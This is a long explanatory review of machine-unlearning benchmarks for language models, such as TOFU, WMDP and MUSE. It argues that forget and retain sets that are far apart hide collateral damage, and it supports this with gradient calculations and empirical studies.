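# Unlearning benchmarks with disjoint forget and retain sets, and why they can overstate success

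## What unlearning benchmarks measure

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn facts and sometimes memorize whole passages from their training text. An unlearning benchmark tests the result using a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. A method does well when the model's scores fall on the forget set and hold steady on the retain set.

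### Why developers remove knowledge

*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces unlearning research to data-protection rules and the need to remove individual training examples from models already in use. European law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and they may do so long after a company has trained a model on it. Copyright adds to the pressure, since authors and programmers have sued AI companies over the use of their books and code as training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) addresses a different concern, that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. If the knowledge were removed from the model, these prompts could not reveal it.

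Whatever the reason for unlearning, the usual standard for success is a model retrained from scratch on the same text minus the forget data. The retrained model can learn whatever the remaining text teaches, but nothing that only the forget data could have taught it. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves the same way. Any loss of knowledge that the retrained model would have is collateral damage.

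Researchers can rarely retrain a model from scratch. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the original training of Llama2-7b, a small model, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their unlearning method took about one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that outsiders often have no access to the training text. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, note that even with access, a single fact may come from too many documents to track down. An older technique reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into portions, training a separate sub-model on each and retraining only the affected one. But it requires a specially designed training process, and Lizzo and Heck consider it impractical for a model that is already trained. Most researchers therefore settle for approximate unlearning, usually a short round of further training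 on the existing model, and need another way to judge the result.

### The four parts of a benchmark

A full benchmark has four parts: forget data, retain data, forget questions and retain questions. Papers often use "forget set" and "retain set" for both the data and the questions, which makes the parts hard to tell apart. Forget data is text that represents the unwanted knowledge, and the unlearning method trains on it. Retain data is text that represents the knowledge that should survive, and many methods train on it at the same time to preserve the rest of what the model knows. After unlearning, evaluators ask the model the forget questions and retain questions.

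A benchmark's training data need not match its test questions. In WMDP (Li et al.), the retain data consists of Wikipedia articles, while the retain questions come from exams. Some benchmarks supply questions but no text. Others use the same question-answer pairs for training and testing, so a method may pass by adjusting to the exact wording.

### The methods under test

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next word of a text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this, adjusting the weights to make the forget data less probable. An example from Eldan and Russinovich shows why this is crude. If the forget data contains "Hello. My name is Harry", training the model not to predict "Harry" mostly makes it misinterpret "my name is". The procedure also has no natural stopping point. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, found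 that plain gradient ascent reduced scores on retain questions to zero.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a replacement for gradient ascent with a brake built in. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by dropping the better answer and treating the forget data as the worse one. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, in this form:

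$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction is the probability of the unwanted answer *y* to prompt *x* under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. β is a constant, and the average runs over the forget data. As the unwanted answer becomes much less likely than it used to be, the fraction approaches zero and the loss flattens, so training pushes the answer's probability down less strongly. This slows the collapse but does not rule it out. In Lee and colleagues' tests, NPO on its own also ended with a retain score of zero.

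Most methods therefore add a term for the retain data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant α sets the weight of the retain data. One version of the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain data. Another uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model's next-word predictions on the retain data close to those of the original model.

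Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. On forget data, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a large random vector, so that later layers can extract little useful information from them. On retain data, it penalises any departure from the original activations.

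Refusal training replaces the answers to the forget questions with refusals and trains the model on them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and also trained the model on the retain data as usual. A model that has learned to abstain may still hold the facts, so the definition of unlearning has to cover both having knowledge and showing it.

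### How evaluators score the answers

On four-choice questions, the score is the share of correct answers, and blind guessing gets 25%. A model that has completely forgotten the material would therefore score 25%, not zero, and a fall from 60% to 40% removes a little over half of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Benchmarks commonly use ROUGE-L recall to measure how similar a free-text answer is to a reference answer. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction" and the model answers "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of romance", eight of the ten reference words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.8. Because the measure rewards wording similar to the reference, low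 scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Still, a low score can mean either that the model has lost the fact or that it has started to produce gibberish.

### Five benchmarks

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented authors. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific body of text). The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The other invented authors form the retain set, and extra retain questions cover real authors and general facts. Because the models learned the invented facts through fine-tuning, a stand-in for the retrained model takes little compute to make. It is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

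TOFU has two main scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three measures on each of three groups of retain questions, so one very low number pulls the whole score down. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, adjusted for length. A statistical test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the stand-in, and a high p-value is a good result because it means the test found no significant difference between the two models. ROUGE alone would be harder to interpret, because Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 on these questions before it was trained on any of the fictional authors, and 0.98 afterwards.

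The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 four-choice questions written by specialists: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the benchmark's purpose. The forget data consists of biomedical papers and passages on hacking from GitHub; Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry. They first collected text on general biology and computing as retain data, but replaced it with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the retain data had little in common with the forget data. The retain questions come mainly from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, leaving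 about a sixth of the original margin above chance (25%), while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Who's Harry Potter is the oldest of the five. Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget J. K. Rowling's novels by training it to continue passages from them as if the names were unfamiliar. The forget questions are 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the story. GPT-4 sorted the completions by how much they revealed about the books, with details unique to the books counting five times as much as typical themes. The resulting familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. There is no retain data, and general tests of common sense and reasoning serve as the retain questions. Accuracy on one of these tests, HellaSwag, fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

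MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses two bodies of text. The first is a set of BBC news articles published after August 2023, which MUSE splits at random into forget data, retain data and a held-out portion. In the second, the forget data is the Harry Potter series and the retain data comes from a fan encyclopedia about it. Evaluators check whether the model still recites the forget data, whether it can answer questions about it, whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data, and how well the model answers questions about the retain data. They then repeat these tests with larger forget sets and with several removals in a row. MUSE also includes a fine-tuned reference model that never saw the forget data. On the news articles, the original model scored 63.9 on forget questions, while the reference model scored 33.1 because a model can guess some answers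 without having seen the articles. Gradient ascent scored 0.0, which is worse than the reference model but would count as perfect forgetting in a benchmark without one.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests whether unlearning methods can remove knowledge of 200 famous people that models learned about in ordinary training. Jin and colleagues supply only the target's name, with no forget or retain data, and suggest having the model write its own forget data before unlearning. More than half of the 13,131 forget questions are adversarial, worded to elicit knowledge the model should have lost. Unusually, the retain questions include 11,379 on near knowledge, harmless facts close to the target, which the team found by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page. RWKU scores both sets of questions by ROUGE-L recall and tests reasoning, truthfulness and fluency separately.

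### How much rests on this format

Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2024 in an open online list of work on language-model unlearning. Of these, 82% evaluated their methods with a forget set and a retain set, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used any of the five most common forget sets made up almost half of the list and received about 80% of its citations. The exact shares deserve some caution because they depend on which papers the list's maintainers chose to include, but the work is clearly concentrated on a few benchmarks.

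*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still unlearns from the WMDP texts with Wikitext as retain data, and reports MMLU accuracy as the measure of what the model retained. Papers have also used RWKU and MUSE. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), for example, uses both to test attacks on unlearned models.

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, wrote that relying on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". They also reported that RMU removed too much knowledge, since accuracy held up in college biology but fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security. They partly blamed Wikitext, which does not indicate which biology knowledge the method should keep. Eldan and Russinovich thought their prompts could miss knowledge that a more determined questioner would extract. They also suspected that their method might erase more than the novels, such as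 what the model knew from the Wikipedia article about them, and assumed that a little further training would restore that knowledge.

Maini and colleagues noted that TOFU provides an exact retain set, which nobody has in practice. They expected text close in meaning to the forget data to be a good substitute. Jin and colleagues pointed out that retain data is usually a tiny sample of the model's training data, so a skewed sample can itself distort the model.

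Papers that report the scores seldom mention such caveats. Thaker and colleagues found several papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, and most papers in their survey that used these benchmarks cited them as plain evidence of success. In October 2024 they went further than any of the benchmark papers had, concluding that the benchmarks give an overly optimistic picture of unlearning, and at worst a misleading one. One reason they gave is that researchers can tune a method to the test questions, knowingly or not. The other is that the forget and retain sets are disjoint, with no item, fact or entity in common, so the benchmarks don't test cases in which unwanted and wanted knowledge depend on each other.

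Hu, Kale and colleagues (May 2025), a team with several of the same members, made the second reason more precise. They argue that the forget and retain sets are "highly disparate", meaning very different from each other as well as disjoint, and that this makes unlearning methods look more effective than they are. To test this, they built BLUR, a benchmark in which the two sets overlap.

Forget and retain sets can be disjoint, meaning they share no items, and still be similar. MUSE splits its news articles into disjoint sets, but the articles all come from the same broadcaster and the same months. WMDP's questions on viruses and its Wikipedia articles are disjoint and also differ greatly in subject and style. The sets must be disjoint because a model cannot both forget and retain the same item. But designers choose how similar the sets are, and critics of the common benchmarks argue that this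 choice makes the tested methods look better than they are.

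## Why a distant retain set hides damage

A distant retain set makes an unlearning method look better for two reasons. Unlearning does most of its harm to knowledge close to the forget set, so distant retain questions test the knowledge least likely to be damaged. Benchmarks also report averages, so the few questions on a broad exam that are close to the forget set hardly change its score. The two effects compound, because training on distant retain data leaves the nearby knowledge unprotected and the retain questions then don't test it.

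### How one training step spreads

A language model stores everything it knows in one set of weights, so a change that removes one fact can alter the answers to others. A short calculation estimates by how much. The loss on an item, such as a question with its answer, measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient ascent on a forget item moves the weights *w* a short way along that item's gradient:

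$$\Delta w = \eta\, g_f$$

Here η is the step size. The loss on some retained item, with gradient *g<sub>r</sub>*, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx g_r \cdot \Delta w = \eta\, g_r \cdot g_f = \eta\, \lVert g_r\rVert\, \lVert g_f\rVert \cos\theta$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so it is large when both items depend on the same weights in the same way. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. When the cosine is negative, the unlearning step improves the retained item.

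Suppose every gradient has length 1 and the step size is 0.1. One step raises the loss on the forget item by 0.1. It raises the loss by 0.08 on a near item whose gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the forget gradient, and by 0.005 on a distant item whose cosine is 0.05. An evaluator who tests only the distant item will miss the damage to the near item, which is 16 times as large.

The formula predates language model unlearning. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) used it to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, so it describes one small step well but a whole unlearning run only roughly, because the gradients change along the way. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) computes the same dot product at each unlearning step to judge how an objective affects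 the targeted data and everything else.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, asked how far a cleverer step could avoid the harm. They consider every weight change up to a maximum length *R* that raises the forget loss by at least some amount *Q*, and look for the one that is best for the retain data. For gradients of fixed length, the lowest achievable cost never falls as the dot product rises. Above a certain threshold, every permitted change makes the retain loss worse. With gradients of length 1, the threshold is a cosine of

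$$\sqrt{1-(Q/R)^2}$$

If each step must achieve 60% of the largest possible rise in forget loss, damage becomes unavoidable when the cosine between the forget and retain gradients exceeds 0.8. If it must achieve 90%, the threshold drops to about 0.44. Faster forgetting therefore harms more of the model's other knowledge. Chen and colleagues average the retain gradient over the retain data, so whether damage looks avoidable depends on what that data contains. If it contains only distant text, the dot product is small and damage looks avoidable, even when every permitted step would damage an item close to the forget set.

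Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the damage from a whole run of gradient ascent in a much simpler model, linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. They delete one training point, run gradient ascent on it and compare the result with a retrained model. The extra squared error on a retained point is, on average, proportional to the square of the dot product between the two points' features. The square appears because the original errors on the two points are almost uncorrelated, so changing the prediction for one reduces the error on the other about as often as it increases it. These effects cancel on average, leaving a second-order term that can only increase the error. If the feature vectors have length 1, a retained point whose dot product with the deleted point is 0.8 suffers on average 256 times as much damage as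 one whose dot product is 0.05. The exact ratio won't carry over to language models, which are not linear, but in linear regression too the harm is concentrated near the deleted item.

### Why distant retain data gives little protection

Most unlearning methods train on retain data as well, and one might expect this to protect near knowledge. Whether it does depends on another dot product. If each step also lowers the loss on retain data with gradient *g<sub>d</sub>*, weighted by α, the loss on a near item *n* changes by about

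$$\Delta L_n \approx \eta\,(g_n\cdot g_f - \alpha\, g_n\cdot g_d)$$

The retain data protects the near item only to the extent that their gradients align. With the same invented numbers, if α is 1 and the near item's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with that of the distant retain text, the near item's loss rises by 0.075 instead of 0.08, so about 94% of the damage remains. The loss on the distant text falls by 0.095, so an evaluator would see improvement on the retain set.

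The KL penalty, which ties the model to its original predictions on retain data, is zero at the start of unlearning, and so is its gradient. It acts only once the model's predictions have drifted from the originals. Since unlearning barely changes predictions on distant text, the penalty can stay small however much knowledge close to the forget set has changed. The same is true of RMU's penalty on changes to the activations.

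Retain data closer to the forget topic would better protect related knowledge, but it would probably also be closer to the forget data, so training on it would undo some of the forgetting. This may be why RMU worked better in the WMDP paper with Wikipedia articles as retain data than with general biology texts.

Even a retain set that includes every retained item can miss damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier, with more features than training examples. The unlearning method gives the forget items random labels and keeps training on every retained item with its correct label. In the limit of long training, the model agrees with a retrained model on all the retained items. The two can still disagree on a new input, by an amount that depends on how much of the input's features comes from the forget items. Retain questions that repeat the retain data would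 therefore show perfect preservation even if new questions about the same neighbourhood got worse answers. The proof covers only random-label methods, but other benchmarks that use the same question-answer pairs for training and testing could miss damage in the same way.

### How averages dilute the damage

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exam has 14,000 questions, of which 400 test near knowledge, and that a model answers 70% of both kinds correctly. After unlearning, its accuracy on the near questions falls to 30% and nothing else changes. The model has lost 160 correct answers out of 14,000, so its overall score drops by about 1.1 points, from 70% to 68.9%. A method that lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points in every subject would produce the same overall score with almost no harm to near knowledge.

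In general, the overall drop is

$$d = s\,d_{\text{near}} + (1-s)\,d_{\text{rest}}$$

where *s* is the share of near questions, here just under 3%. The result for RMU on WMDP has this look: overall MMLU accuracy hardly moved, while accuracy in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

The two effects compound in the equation. Training on distant retain data does little to protect near knowledge, so *d*<sub>near</sub> increases, while testing on distant retain questions reduces *s*. If the retain set contains no near questions, *s* is zero and the score stays the same whatever happens to near knowledge. Developers then have little reason to change anything. In the invented exam, better retain data that cut the near loss from 40 points to 10 would improve the overall score by only 0.9 points. If the same data also made forgetting slightly worse, a developer who compared the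 two headline scores might well go back to the distant text.

A harmonic mean, such as TOFU's model utility, makes damage somewhat easier to see. If eight of TOFU's nine numbers are 0.7 and the ninth is 0.1, their harmonic mean is 0.42, while their ordinary mean is 0.63. But each of the nine is itself an ordinary mean over a group of questions, so the harmonic mean only exposes damage that affects a whole group. Questions close to the forget set therefore need their own group, and preferably their own score. *PreUnlearn* (2026), for example, measures losses separately on the forget set, on close passages and on other subjects.

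### Damage by distance in language models

TOFU has three groups of retain questions, at increasing distances from the forget set: other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues tracked all three while Llama-2-7B unlearned ten invented authors through gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data. ROUGE scores fell sharply for both the forget set and the other invented authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for world facts. If world facts had been the only retain questions, the method would have seemed almost harmless.

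Performance on the invented authors fell most, even though the method trained on them throughout. Maini and colleagues call this knowledge entanglement and compare it to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. They add that it would not be surprising if unlearning invented biographies made a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly, since training methods are designed to generalise.

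The ordering has another possible explanation. The model learned about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning, but it learned about real authors and world facts in its original training. Recently learned facts may be easier to remove. The ordering also disappears in some of the other runs, where the curves meet at very low scores because the model has started to produce gibberish. The damage is then so widespread that even a distant retain set reveals it.

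*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of recent fine-tuning by testing knowledge from original training. A language model wrote its almost 353,000 questions, which cover the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic in WMDP's biology questions. In all eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the paper tested, accuracy dropped most near the target and the loss shrank with distance. The original model did well at every distance, so harder questions near the target cannot explain the pattern. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had reported minimal losses.

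For gradient difference and for TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering, the drops were steep at all distances, not just near the forgotten topics. The drops at short distances are also hard to interpret, because the articles closest to a WMDP topic are not all harmless. The nearest one to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about the weaponization of anthrax, which a developer would presumably want to remove. The drop at short distances therefore includes both collateral damage and intended forgetting, and we can't tell how much of each from its size alone.

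Rinberg and colleagues also found that performance dropped much less on questions about the immediate neighbours than on the WMDP questions themselves. They infer that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Another possible reason is that specialists wrote the WMDP questions, which could make them closer to the biomedical papers in the forget data than questions based on an encyclopedia are. Either way, damage near the target can exceed damage far from it and still be much smaller than the change on the forget questions.

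*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same tendency when it measured distance between internal representations instead. Answers to retain items closer to the forget set lost more ROUGE-L similarity to the original model's answers.

### Comparison with retrained image classifiers

A retrained model would show which losses are collateral, but one is rarely available for large language models. Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so Dolgova and Stich used them to measure the gap between unlearned and retrained models on each example. They first deleted all the nines from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Digits whose representations were closer to those of nines lost more accuracy relative to retraining, under both gradient ascent and random labelling.

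The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It deleted half of the training images of couches, which is harder than deleting a whole class because the model should still recognise couches. A retrained model correctly classified 47.4% of the deleted images and 99.7% of the couches that remained in its training data. A second version deleted 90% of the couches. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between unlearned and retrained models on the retained images.

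| Method | All retained images, half of couches deleted | Retained couches, half deleted | All retained images, 90% of couches deleted | Retained couches, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −2.1 | −81.2 |
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −5.1 | −66.4 |
| Random labels | −5.3 | −11.4 | −5.6 | −30.8 |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | −5.8 | −4.5 | −5.8 | −6.8 |

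Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, has the best overall score in both versions. With half of the couches deleted, it loses only 0.3 points overall but misclassifies about a quarter of the retained couches. With 90% deleted, it recognises only 17.6% of the retained couches, against 98.8% for the retrained model. These errors barely change the overall score because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the retained couches make up 0.5% of the retain data when half are deleted and 0.1% when 90% are. Misclassifying all of them would lower the overall score by about 0.5 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

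The average also misranks the methods. With half of the couches deleted, ranking the methods by overall score almost reverses their ranking by accuracy on retained couches. Plain fine-tuning on the retain data ranks last by overall score but first by accuracy on retained couches. It is not a good unlearning method, though, because it protected the remaining couches partly by forgetting too little. It still classified 79% of the deleted couches correctly, far above the retrained model's 47.4%.

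When Dolgova and Stich sorted the images by similarity to the deleted ones, the gap to the retrained model was again widest among the most similar, for both retained images and new test images. The pattern also held for five other classes and for a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers. Unlearning need not cause this much damage. Their own method, which takes its training targets from a small model trained on nearby retained images, came within 2.2 points of the retrained model on the retained couches in the first version.

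The size of these losses depends on how the experiment was designed. Dolgova and Stich tuned each method for the lowest accuracy on the deleted images, provided that accuracy stayed above 70% on retained couches and above 90% overall. A method could therefore misclassify nearly 30% of the retained couches and still qualify. Deleted and retained couches also share a label, so they are about as close as two disjoint sets can be. Dolgova and Stich describe the tests as controlled settings designed to isolate the effect, with a fairly uniform forget set. They leave other kinds of model and data to future work.

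### Changing the model while the data stays the same

The studies so far compare near and distant items within one model, but these items may also differ in other ways, such as how often the training text mentioned them. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. This let them test whether entanglement, the degree to which forget and retain knowledge share structure inside the model, makes unlearning more harmful.

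They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. In each layer block, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to process other text without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models spent 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their training in this phase. By three measures of the distance between internal representations, biology moved further from everything else as this share grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models are closer to two clusters than to six even steps.

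Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on every model and compared how much retain loss rose for the same rise in forget loss. Under weighted gradient ascent, a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently, retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. RMU gave a similar ratio. The third method, weight divergence regularization, trains on retain data while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the rise was only 1.3 times as large in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Shared structure may affect this method less because it never computes a gradient on the forget data.

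The RMU result calls for caution. RMU did about a hundred times less damage to retain performance than weight divergence regularization, so even a fourfold difference in that damage is small. One of the more entangled models, with 20% special training, also did about as well as the least entangled ones.

The study also included near knowledge, which consisted of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment that the unlearning methods never trained on. Unlearning damaged knowledge of these articles more than knowledge of the other retained articles. With weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model again had about four times as much damage as the less entangled cluster. The order was the same with weight divergence regularization, but the error ranges overlapped. There was no clear order with RMU. Wybitul and colleagues think the losses were too small to reveal one, and do not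 conclude that entanglement makes no difference.

They also acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. The special training may have altered other properties of the models, some of which could have made unlearning easier. The design does rule out differences in texts or unlearning algorithms as the explanation. The models are tiny by current standards, and the study measures loss on text instead of correct answers, so the fourfold figure does not predict what a developer would find in a large model. The result does support the mechanism in the gradient account, in which unlearning the forget set damages the retain set through structure the two share.

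### Links among the forgotten facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, also study entanglement, but they use the term for links among the forgotten facts themselves. They don't test whether unlearning damages retained facts. For each of two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and the US senators of 2000 to 2010, they built a network of people, places and other entities that appear together in the source texts. They then scored each question by how many entities it names and how close these are to the most prominent ones.

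Before unlearning, four models were more likely to answer the highly connected questions correctly, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with the method from *Who's Harry Potter*, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retain data, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models were now less likely to answer the highly connected questions correctly than the others.

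Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other forget items, so each step of gradient ascent on one also damages the others. This explanation fits the gradient account, in which harm accumulates wherever gradients align, and it would apply equally to a harmless fact with the same connections. The evidence is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers.

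Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected entities, and recall changed in the direction the correlations predicted. Under gradient ascent, naming more entities cut correct answers from 13% to 4%. They take this as evidence of cause and effect. But rewriting a question changes the prompt, not the model's internal structure, and a question that names more people may also contain more hints or distractions.

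## Measuring how far apart the two sets are

An evaluator should measure how far the retain questions are from the forget questions before trusting a retain score. If they are far apart, a retain score that holds steady after unlearning is weak evidence that the model kept knowledge close to the forget set, whatever the unlearning method. The basic measurements take little computation because they need only the original model and the benchmark's own questions and texts.

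### Where the known benchmarks stand

TOFU's forget and retain sets are disjoint, since they share no fictional authors, but they are very close in form because GPT-4 wrote all the biographies and questions to one pattern. *SEPS* (2025) describes retain sets of this kind as neighbouring examples, which come from a similar distribution to the forget data but exclude the targets.

WMDP is usually paired with MMLU, which is much more distant. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, which according to *ICCU* (2026) range from elementary mathematics and US history to law and philosophy. Only a few of these subjects, such as virology and computer security, are close to the knowledge WMDP is meant to remove.

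The retain data for WMDP varies from paper to paper. Many papers train on Wikitext, but *TULIP* (2026) uses the biology and computing texts that come with the benchmark because they are close in content to the forget data. It adds that general retain data may favour general exams such as MMLU. Two papers that both report "WMDP and MMLU" may therefore have tested their methods on quite different tasks. Even the closer texts may be easy to tell apart from the forget data, since *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) notes that different sets of keywords distinguished the forget and retain computing texts during collection.

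MUSE has the closest sets of the three. Its news articles are split at random, so two reports of one story can land in different sets, and some people and events probably appear in both. For the books, MUSE uses a different kind of text in each set to imitate a realistic request. The novels and the encyclopedia articles have no text in common, but they share characters, spells and plot, so their facts overlap.

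| Sets | What they have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget authors and other invented authors | Format, origin, type of fact | Names and biographies |
| WMDP and MMLU | Multiple-choice format, a few subjects | Most subjects |
| MUSE, news | Broadcaster, period, style | The articles |
| MUSE, books | Characters and events | Kind of text |

MUSE's reference model is trained without the forget data, so it shows how well a model should do on the retain questions after ideal unlearning. On the news articles, it scores 55.0 on these questions, against 55.2 for the original model. On the books, it scores 74.5, against 66.9 for the original. Good unlearning should therefore barely lower the score on either retain set.

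The methods that Lee and colleagues tested on the books fell well short of this. Four of them combined gradient ascent or NPO with some form of retain training, and their retain scores were between 10.7 and 44.6. Two others stayed close to the original 66.9: the method from *Who's Harry Potter*, with 63.6, and task vectors, which edits the weights by simple arithmetic, with 64.7. But these two only slightly lowered the scores on the forget questions, to 55.7 and 52.4, compared with 59.4 before unlearning and 28.9 for the reference model. With sets this close, every method visibly failed at either forgetting or retaining. RMU, by contrast, lost only one point on MMLU, but the models and methods also differ, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

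### Sorting the questions with a simple rule

The first check is whether a trivial rule can tell forget questions from retain questions. Thaker and colleagues found one for TOFU. Every question-answer pair gives the author's full name in either the question or the answer, so they wrote a filter that searches the prompt and the model's reply for the names of authors in the forget set, and replaces the reply with an apology if it finds one.

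The filter blocked every forget question in the two smaller versions of the task and 99.7% in the largest, where it missed one question-answer pair that gives only a surname. It blocked none of the retain questions, including those on real authors and world facts. The model behind the filter still contains all the information it learned about the forget authors. TOFU's statistical measure of forgetting doesn't detect this either, because it becomes undefined when the filter gives every answer containing a forbidden name a probability of zero.

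For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues added a linear classifier, a simple yes-or-no output layer, to the language model Llama-2-7B. They first trained it to separate the benchmark's forget and retain texts, but it then sorted the test questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. Next they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU test questions and tested it on the other half. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that of RMU. The figures for the original model and RMU cover all the questions, while those for the classifier cover only the held-out half.

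| | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Linear classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 66.0 |

The classifier matches RMU on biology without changing the model's knowledge. It lowers accuracy far less than RMU does in the two MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, but more on MMLU as a whole. It is much less successful on WMDP's computer security questions, which suggests that these are harder to distinguish from ordinary exam questions.

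*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) introduced ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions. When the classifier flags a prompt, ECO distorts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so that the answer gets worse but stays fluent. Thaker and colleagues found that, in the first version of the work, the WMDP classifier was trained on the test questions rather than the forget texts.

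The testing software puts a header naming the topic above every question. MMLU topics often contain the word "college", as in "college biology", and WMDP topics do not. The classifier had learned to look for that word, and it sorted the questions perfectly when the header was present. Without the header, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than tossing a coin. The ECO paper reports how often its classifiers err in each direction, but error rates measured on prompts with the header cannot show whether a classifier depends on it.

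A method that only sorts prompts can score well because the benchmark scores the two sets separately. Suppose the original model answers a share *A<sub>f</sub>* of the forget questions and *A<sub>r</sub>* of the retain questions correctly. A sorter flags a share *t* of the forget questions and, by mistake, a share *u* of the retain questions. If the model has to guess on every flagged question, with a chance *c* of being right, the scores are

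$$\text{forget score} = (1-t)\,A_f + t\,c, \qquad \text{retain score} = (1-u)\,A_r + u\,c$$

A perfect sorter has *t* = 1 and *u* = 0, which brings the forget score down to chance and leaves the retain score unchanged, the best result the benchmark allows. Even with a sorter that caught only 90% of WMDP's biology questions and wrongly flagged 2% of MMLU, the model in the table would score 28.9% on the biology questions and 57.4% on MMLU, slightly better than RMU on both.

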